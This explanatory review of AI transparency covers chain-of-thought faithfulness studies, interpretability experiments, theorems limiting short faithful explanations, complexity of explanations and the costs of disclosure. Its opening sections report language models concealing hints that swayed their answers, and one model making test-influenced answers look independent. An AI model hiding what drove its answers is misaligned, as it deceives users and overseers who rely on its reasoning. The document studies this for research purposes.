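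Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight models from nine developers, with 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time, compared with 53.9% for hints that appealed to a user's opinion. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer learns much less. The keyword search somewhat overstates honesty, since a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it.

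These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints from a user's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. DeepSeek-R1 scored 59% rather than 39% in a study by James Chua and Owain Evans. In another study, on logic puzzles, it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Comparing models within one study makes sense, but a single figure such as "39% faithful" means little by itself.

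Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. They gave several small models hints, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. At least 80% of the resulting reasoning did not mention the hint. They then ran other tests on these cases.

In one test, researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer stayed the same, the reasoning had made no difference to it. The answer changed in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. In another test, they sampled many responses to each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the hint reached nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the others. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black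 squares, sampling more responses hardly raised this chance for the small models.

Their most informative test separates the hint's direct effect from its effect through the reasoning:

direct effect = p(hint, old reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

Here p is the probability of the hinted answer, the old reasoning is what the model wrote without the hint, and the new reasoning is what it wrote with the hint. Suppose the probability is 10% with neither the hint nor the new reasoning, 40% with only the hint, and 35% with only the new reasoning. The direct effect is then 30 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25. For the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect in every small model and task, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

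So the reasoning does affect the answer. But this result is less reassuring than Zaman and Srivastava suggest. A chain of thought that argued skilfully for the professor's answer while hiding where it came from would also have a large indirect effect, and its reader would still not learn about the professor. A user also normally sees one response, not the most candid of 16. They are right that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is false, but for disclosure, leaving out the factor that changed the answer is still a serious fault. Their measurements are also rough, because the model that judged whether a hint had been mentioned found only 31% of the real mentions, although the main results held when they kept only reasoning that contained no words from the hint.

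Deleting single steps from a model's reasoning to test whether its answer depends on them can mislead in both directions. A model may still answer 12 for the square root of 144 after someone removes the step "144 = 12 × 12", because it has also memorized the fact. Conversely, Barez and colleagues warn that the answer may change because the edited reasoning is so unlike the model's own writing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions about the same kind of explanation.

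Newer models aren't necessarily more transparent. OpenAI reports in its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning in ordinary tests was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that it sometimes made an answer influenced by the test look as if it had been reached independently.

Many researchers still rely on written reasoning. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025. In 21.7% of them, the method or the safety argument would fail if the reasoning didn't reflect the model's computation. This was also true of 14 out of 35 papers on medical AI.

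A safer way to use a chain of thought is to break it into separate claims and test each one on the model. If a model writes that it rejected a loan because of the applicant's low income, the lender can raise the income in the prompt and see whether the decision changes. The lender should also change facts that the reasoning doesn't mention, such as the applicant's name, because testing only the stated claims would miss the most important omissions.

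### Whether people understand

A faithful explanation can still make people's decisions worse. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 Americans estimated the prices of New York City apartments. Four groups had help from a linear model, and a fifth had no model. Two of the four groups had a model with two features, and two had one with eight. In each pair, one group saw the model's coefficients and predictions, and the other saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same eight facts about each, and everyone with a model saw the same predictions, so any difference between the four groups with a model came from how the researchers presented it.

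Participants practised on ten apartments and then moved on to twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients guessed its predictions best. But they didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have improved their estimates. On the two unusual apartments, people who could see the coefficients were less likely to correct the model's mistake than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment, with prices closer to the American average.

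The likely reason is that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note that an apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients practically disappeared. In the third, participants made an estimate before they saw the model, and those shown the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. This second remedy is less certain because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared separate experiments rather than randomly assigned groups. The participants were members of the public paid a flat fee, so professional valuers might do better.

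The insurer could adopt both remedies with little effort. Its staff could write down a rough estimate before seeing the formula's answer, and the software could flag odd inputs, such as a BMI of 0.003 caused by entering height in centimetres.

Readable models don't reliably solve this problem. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) studied models for public policy and found that people could explain black boxes about as well as interpretable models. It suggests that extra information may confuse people, and that interpretable models have weaknesses of their own. For example, readers may mistake the root of a decision tree for its most important feature, as Sokol and Vogt note. The result doesn't undermine Rudin's argument that a readable model gives a more faithful account than an explanation added afterward. But if the insurer published a tree, it could print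 the permutation importances beside it, 160 for smoking and 50 for BMI, and then ask some readers which feature they think matters more.

Checking that readers understand an explanation takes more than asking whether they like it. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people saw an AI agent's strategy as a decision tree, a computer program, or one of two versions of a written description. They then predicted what the agent would do. On average, people with the tree got 1.1 to 1.3 more predictions right than people with either description, yet participants preferred to use the descriptions. But people with little computer science experience got about two more predictions right with one of the descriptions than with the tree. A developer who tests an explanation only on colleagues could easily choose the wrong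 format for customers.

Displays of interactions, including Oh's labels and the groups of words that SPEX finds, need the same kind of trial. The insurer could start with its own model, showing one group separate scores for a smoker with a high BMI (20 for smoking and 12 for BMI) and another group the joint table, with predictions of 5, 7, 15 and 37. Both groups would estimate how much the prediction would fall if a smoker's BMI dropped below 30, and how much it would fall if a non-smoker's did. The correct answers are 22 and 2, but someone who relied on the separate scores would probably answer 12 both times.

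The trial should include a mistake for participants to catch, because a display can help people predict a model's output but make them worse at noticing its errors. For example, participants could see a prediction of 15 instead of 37 for a smoker who weighs 100 kilograms and is 1.75 metres tall. If half of one group and 70% of the other notice the mistake, the insurer would need about 93 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

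## How far a complex model can be made transparent

People often call large models too complex to be transparent. They could mean that a model is too big to read, that no short description of it exists, that finding one would take too much computing, or that several descriptions fit equally well. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

### Size

Reading the parameters of a trillion-parameter model at one per second, without sleeping, would take a person about 32,000 years. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, assume a faster rate, the normal reading speed for English nonfiction of 238 words a minute. Someone who read at that speed without stopping could take in about 4 billion bits a year. At 16 bits per parameter, they would need four years to read a model with a billion parameters and 4,000 years to read one with a trillion.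 Remembering the parameters would be harder still, since the record for memorizing the digits of pi is 70,000, which is about as much information as 14,500 parameters.

These figures alone don't show that a large model is hard to explain, because a long object can have a short description. The string "01" repeated a million times has two million characters, but one line of code produces it. A network that averaged a million copies of the insurer's 13-parameter network would have 13 million parameters but little more to explain. How transparent a model can be made therefore depends on whether it has a shorter description that people could understand.

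### Working through the steps

The blog post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* raises a problem with Lipton's simulatability, which requires that a person be able to work through a model's every step in reasonable time. Anyone who can do that can do whatever the model does, so a model that outperforms people could never be transparent in this sense.

The argument applies only to a person who already has the model. For example, a clerk with the insurer's formula predicts costs better than the same clerk without it. A commenter on the post adds that training could in theory discover a very simple rule that nobody had thought of, which would be superhuman and easy to follow. Deep learning doesn't normally produce such rules, so the problem remains for large networks.

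The post replies that understanding need not mean simulation. It gives the example of Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move in a game by trying out many possible continuations. Nobody could do this by hand fast enough to match a strong program, but a student could learn the method and carry it out slowly on paper. The post therefore suggests testing whether a person can study an algorithm for a few hours and then run it with a pen and a blank sheet of paper. Most neural networks fail because nobody can memorize the weights. Commenters pointed out that a large decision tree fails too, and that the test is close to a test of whether the algorithm can be compressed.

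This is a better standard than simulation in real time, but meeting it doesn't answer every question. Someone who understands tree search perfectly may still not know why a chess program gave up its queen.

### A theorem about short explanations

Suzuki and Wang prove that if the environment is complex and the model performs well, an explanation of the model can't be both short and completely faithful. They use shortness as a proxy for interpretability, since nobody can understand an explanation too long to read. Their theorem covers every kind of explanation, unlike the theorem on attribution.

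The Kolmogorov complexity of an output y given an input x, written C(y|x), is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. It is small for a string that repeats "01" and large for a random string. Fewer than one in a thousand bit strings have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

The perplexity of a model on a correct output y is 1/Q(y|x), where Q(y|x) is the probability the model gives to y for the input x. Better models have lower perplexity. A model that gives y a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and the base-2 logarithm of that is 3 bits.

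An explanation e is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the model's probability for every possible output, to any precision. The theorem is

−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here |e| is the number of characters in the explanation of the model's behaviour on x, L is the maximum number of bits per character, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output. The same inequality holds for averages over all the cases the model handles. If the outputs are complex, either the perplexity has to be large or the explanation has to be long.

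The proof turns the explanation into a program for y:

1. Use e to compute the model's probability for each possible output.
2. Divide the line from 0 to 1 into sections, one for each output, with widths equal to these probabilities. Write down enough binary digits to identify y's section. This takes at most about −log Q(y|x) + 4 digits, so likely outputs need few.
3. Join a fixed decoding program, the explanation and the digits. Together they produce y from x.
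4. No program for y is shorter than C(y|x), so the combined length must be at least that. The term with the factor of 2 pays for marking where the explanation ends, and c covers the fixed parts.

### How strong the theorem is

The inequality requires less than the paper's title suggests. A program can always contain the output and print it, so C(y|x) can't exceed the length of y by more than a constant. An answer of 3,000 characters, or about 500 words, has a complexity of at most about 21,000 bits at 7 bits per character. Apart from the constants, the theorem therefore never requires an explanation of the model's behaviour on that question to exceed about 3,000 characters, which is about a page and short enough for a person to read.

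A global explanation has to cover every question. Suzuki and Wang note only that it must be at least as long as the explanation for any single input, up to a constant, which doesn't raise the limit. Applying the inequality to many questions at once can raise it a lot. Suppose a model has memorized a million random seven-digit phone numbers and gives each one with near certainty. If we treat all the questions as one input and all the numbers as one output, that output contains about 23 million bits and has almost no shorter description, so a completely faithful explanation needs over 3 million characters.

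Large language models have learned a huge number of arbitrary facts, so the theorem's conclusion is almost certainly right for them. But this may not matter much, as the phone book example shows. The explanation "It looks up the name in a memorized list" is short and leaves out every number, yet it is all that most people need.

Nobody can measure how strict the limit is for real language, because Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed in general. Suzuki and Wang rely instead on the hypothesis that no short program writes well, based on how poorly text generation worked before large models. If outputs were complex only because of chance, a good model's perplexity would already account for it, and the theorem would require almost nothing of the explanation. They prove that the complexity can be much larger than chance accounts for, but their example is an environment whose only correct answer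 is one long, patternless string.

The theorem also places few limits on partial explanations. An explanation that gets one probability wrong in the tenth decimal place isn't completely faithful, and Suzuki and Wang leave degrees of faithfulness to future work. The inequality does limit simple surrogates that replace the model. A surrogate is itself a model with a short, complete explanation, so in a complex environment it must predict worse. The theorem doesn't rule out a short, correct answer to a narrower question, such as whether an applicant's name affects a loan decision.

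The theorem also doesn't account for running time. A short program that would run for a thousand years counts as a short explanation, so a short explanation may be useless even where the theorem allows one.

### How hard explanations are to compute

Suppose the insurer reviews every customer with a predicted cost above $16,000, and only smokers with a high BMI exceed that amount. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values settle the decision, whatever the other features are. Not smoking is a sufficient reason for skipping the review, while the sufficient reason for a review is smoking and a high BMI together. A contrastive reason is a set of features that someone could change to reverse the decision. For a smoker with a high BMI, changing either feature would be enough to avoid the review.

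The smallest such set usually makes the best explanation, but it can be hard to find. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) summarizes earlier results, starting with those of Pablo Barceló and colleagues in 2020, and adds new ones. In the table, "polynomial time" means the amount of computation grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. "NP-hard" means no known algorithm guarantees this, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

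| What to find | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient reason for one decision | NP-hard | Harder still |
| Smallest contrastive reason for one decision | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Probabilistic sufficient reason with no unnecessary features, for one decision | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| The same, averaged over a fixed dataset | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

A probabilistic reason is a set of facts that determines the decision with at least a chosen probability. Surprisingly, finding one is easier for a whole dataset than for one person. For one person, adding a true fact can make the decision less certain, so an algorithm may have to try many combinations of facts. For example, one of the insurer's customers is a non-smoker with a high BMI who gets no review. Someone who knew nothing about this customer would put the chance of no review at 90%, since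 only 10% of customers get a review. Someone who knew only about the high BMI would put it at 80%.

Averages don't have this problem. If we pick a random customer and then a second one who shares the known facts, the two get the same decision 82% of the time with no facts known, 84% with BMI known, 90% with smoking known and 100% with both known. Extra facts never lower this average, so an algorithm can remove features one at a time until it can't remove any more.

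Exact Shapley values are also hard to compute for some models. Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that, when features are independent, computing them is about as hard as computing the model's average prediction. Both are easy for linear models and decision trees, but intractable in general for neural networks and even for the probabilities from a logistic regression. Estimating Shapley values takes much less computation. For a model that outputs a probability, about 74,000 random orderings of the features are enough to estimate one feature's Shapley value to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many features there are.

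A circuit is a part of a network that accounts for a particular behaviour, and researchers usually look for the smallest one. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of this search are intractable, even when an approximate answer would do. Some less demanding searches are tractable, such as finding a circuit that contains at least one component it can't do without.

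These results all concern the worst case. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that people routinely solve large NP-hard problems. Better algorithms and hardware have made software for one important class of them between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. Researchers can also change the problem, as in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), which infers a circuit from recorded activations instead of intervening on components. The computation required grows roughly with the square of the number of locations studied. This makes larger searches practical, but a fast method still can't guarantee the smallest circuit in every case.

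### Several accounts of one network

Even with unlimited computing, a search may find more than one right answer. The first of the insurer's small networks starts from a base of 5 (in thousands of dollars) and uses one unit each to add 10 for smoking, 2 for a high BMI and 20 for the combination. With only the combination unit on, a smoker with a high BMI gets 25 and everyone else gets 5, so the $16,000 limit picks out the right people for review. With only the other two units on, the four kinds of customer get 5, 7, 15 and 17, and the limit picks out the same people.

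One account of the reviews is that the network detects a combination, and the other is that it adds up two separate risks. The two accounts use different units, and both reproduce every decision.

Exhaustive searches of small networks trained on logic problems have found that more than one explanation fits at every stage of the analysis. Different circuits can each reproduce a behaviour perfectly, and one circuit can have several interpretations. Several algorithms can also pass a stricter test, in which researchers alter the network's internal activations and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. A single algorithm can also match more than one part of the network.

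The result also depends on the standard of success. If a circuit had to reproduce the insurer's predicted costs instead of its decisions, it would need all three units and the ambiguity would disappear. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the choice of performance measure and threshold can heavily affect which circuit researchers find. It therefore gives each connection a number instead of classifying it as in or out of the circuit.

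People disagree about whether an explanation has to be unique. If its purpose is to predict or control the model, two accounts that work equally well may both be acceptable, but they can still make different predictions in new situations. If the insurer raised the limit to $18,000, the additive account would predict no reviews, while the combination account would correctly predict that they continue. Anyone who publishes an internal explanation should state which rival accounts they tested and what would distinguish them.

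### What disclosure can cost

Some information about a model is easy to reveal, but publishing it can help people game the model. Suppose a smoker is 1.75 metres tall and weighs 92 kilograms, giving a BMI just over 30. Once the insurer publishes its cut-off, this customer can see that writing 91 on the form would lower the prediction by $22,000. Weighing customers would be a better solution than keeping the cut-off secret, and so would using a smooth curve, on which one kilogram hardly matters.

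A competitor could also quickly copy the formula. Companies often have a real interest in secrecy, but it doesn't justify telling customers nothing. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU Court of Justice held that a firm claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

Disclosure can also reveal private information about people in the training data. Vidal and Ferry warn that releasing parameters, predictions or explanations carries this risk. The insurer's four predictions are group averages. If five smokers with a high BMI cost $37,000 on average, and the average rises to $40,000 when a sixth joins the data, anyone who knows the group sizes can work out that the sixth person cost $55,000. The insurer could reduce this risk by rounding the published figures and merging small groups.

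Demands for reasons can also change the reasons people give. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that transparency encourages experts to invent justifications for public use. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, has the more serious worry that experts will act only on reasons non-experts can understand and so lose much of the benefit of their expertise. A developer who has to justify every design choice might drop a good one that is hard to explain. This is a reason to let qualified auditors judge technical choices.

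### Seeing a system and governing it

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2016) questions the common assumption that people who can see inside a system can understand and govern it. It lists ten limitations of transparency. For example, an organization can hide an important fact in a large volume of documents. Disclosure also burdens individuals with finding and interpreting information, which may describe an outdated version of the system. Exposure may change nothing if those responsible are powerful enough to ignore public criticism.

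Full access to a system doesn't guarantee understanding it. Ananny and Crawford cite Google's photo app, which labelled Black people as gorillas. The engineers could inspect the whole system but couldn't say exactly where the fault lay. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the people, institutions and data around a model as well as the model itself.

Ananny and Crawford are right that disclosure isn't enough. A customer who learns that an insurer never tested its cut-off gains little unless someone can order the insurer to test it. But this is a better argument for giving auditors and courts power than for giving them less information. They themselves accept that access to code may be necessary for accountability.

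### Choosing what to reveal

Creel argues that functional, structural and run transparency can each be useful without the others, so people who can't have all three needn't give up on transparency and can seek the one that suits their task. Creel is responding to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who had suggested improving opaque scientific models by trial and error while treating part of their workings as a black box.

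One of Creel's examples is an image classifier at Google. To find out what the network associated with dumbbells, engineers started with random noise and repeatedly altered it so that the network classified it more strongly as a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with arms lifting them. The engineers suspected that the training photographs rarely showed a dumbbell by itself. They could correct this by adding photographs of dumbbells alone, without knowing what each neuron did.

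Suzuki and Wang reach a similar conclusion from their theorem. They recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and designing regulation on the assumption that explanations are incomplete. This is good advice, but a developer deciding which parts matter may prefer the flattering ones. Regulators, auditors and affected people should therefore be able to choose some of what is explained.

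Partial transparency is least satisfactory when the question is whether a model has any hidden behaviour. The pictures of arms revealed one fault, but more pictures could not show that there were no others. A fact about the design can sometimes rule out a particular behaviour. For example, the insurer's formula can't respond directly to a customer's name, because the name isn't an input. But a language model receives the whole text, so an auditor can test for particular hidden behaviours but can seldom rule out all of them.

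### What automated readers could change

AI systems can read a model's parameters much faster than people can. A million copies of a system, each reading one parameter per second, would read a trillion parameters in under 12 days. AI agents already write descriptions of neurons, as in Tigges and colleagues' work on Qwen, and other systems edit prompts to explain unexpected behaviour. Better agents could also trace connections, propose competing explanations and run experiments to distinguish between them. The few hours a person needs to understand one attribution graph are therefore a poor guide to what will be practical in a few years.

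Automation won't remove the other limits. An AI system might understand a model in great detail, but its explanations to people still have to be short, so they will be incomplete for a complex model. The worst-case results on computation apply to machines too. People would also need a reason to trust the AI system's report, especially if the system is as opaque as the model it describes.

The best remedy is to ask for claims that are hard to find but easy to check, such as contrastive reasons. Finding the smallest input change that reverses a decision may take enormous computing power, but once an AI system proposes a change, a person can confirm that it reverses the decision by running the model once. It takes more work to confirm that no smaller change exists, or that a set of features settles the decision whatever else varies. An automated report should therefore separate the claims readers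 can test in a few runs from those they have to take on trust.
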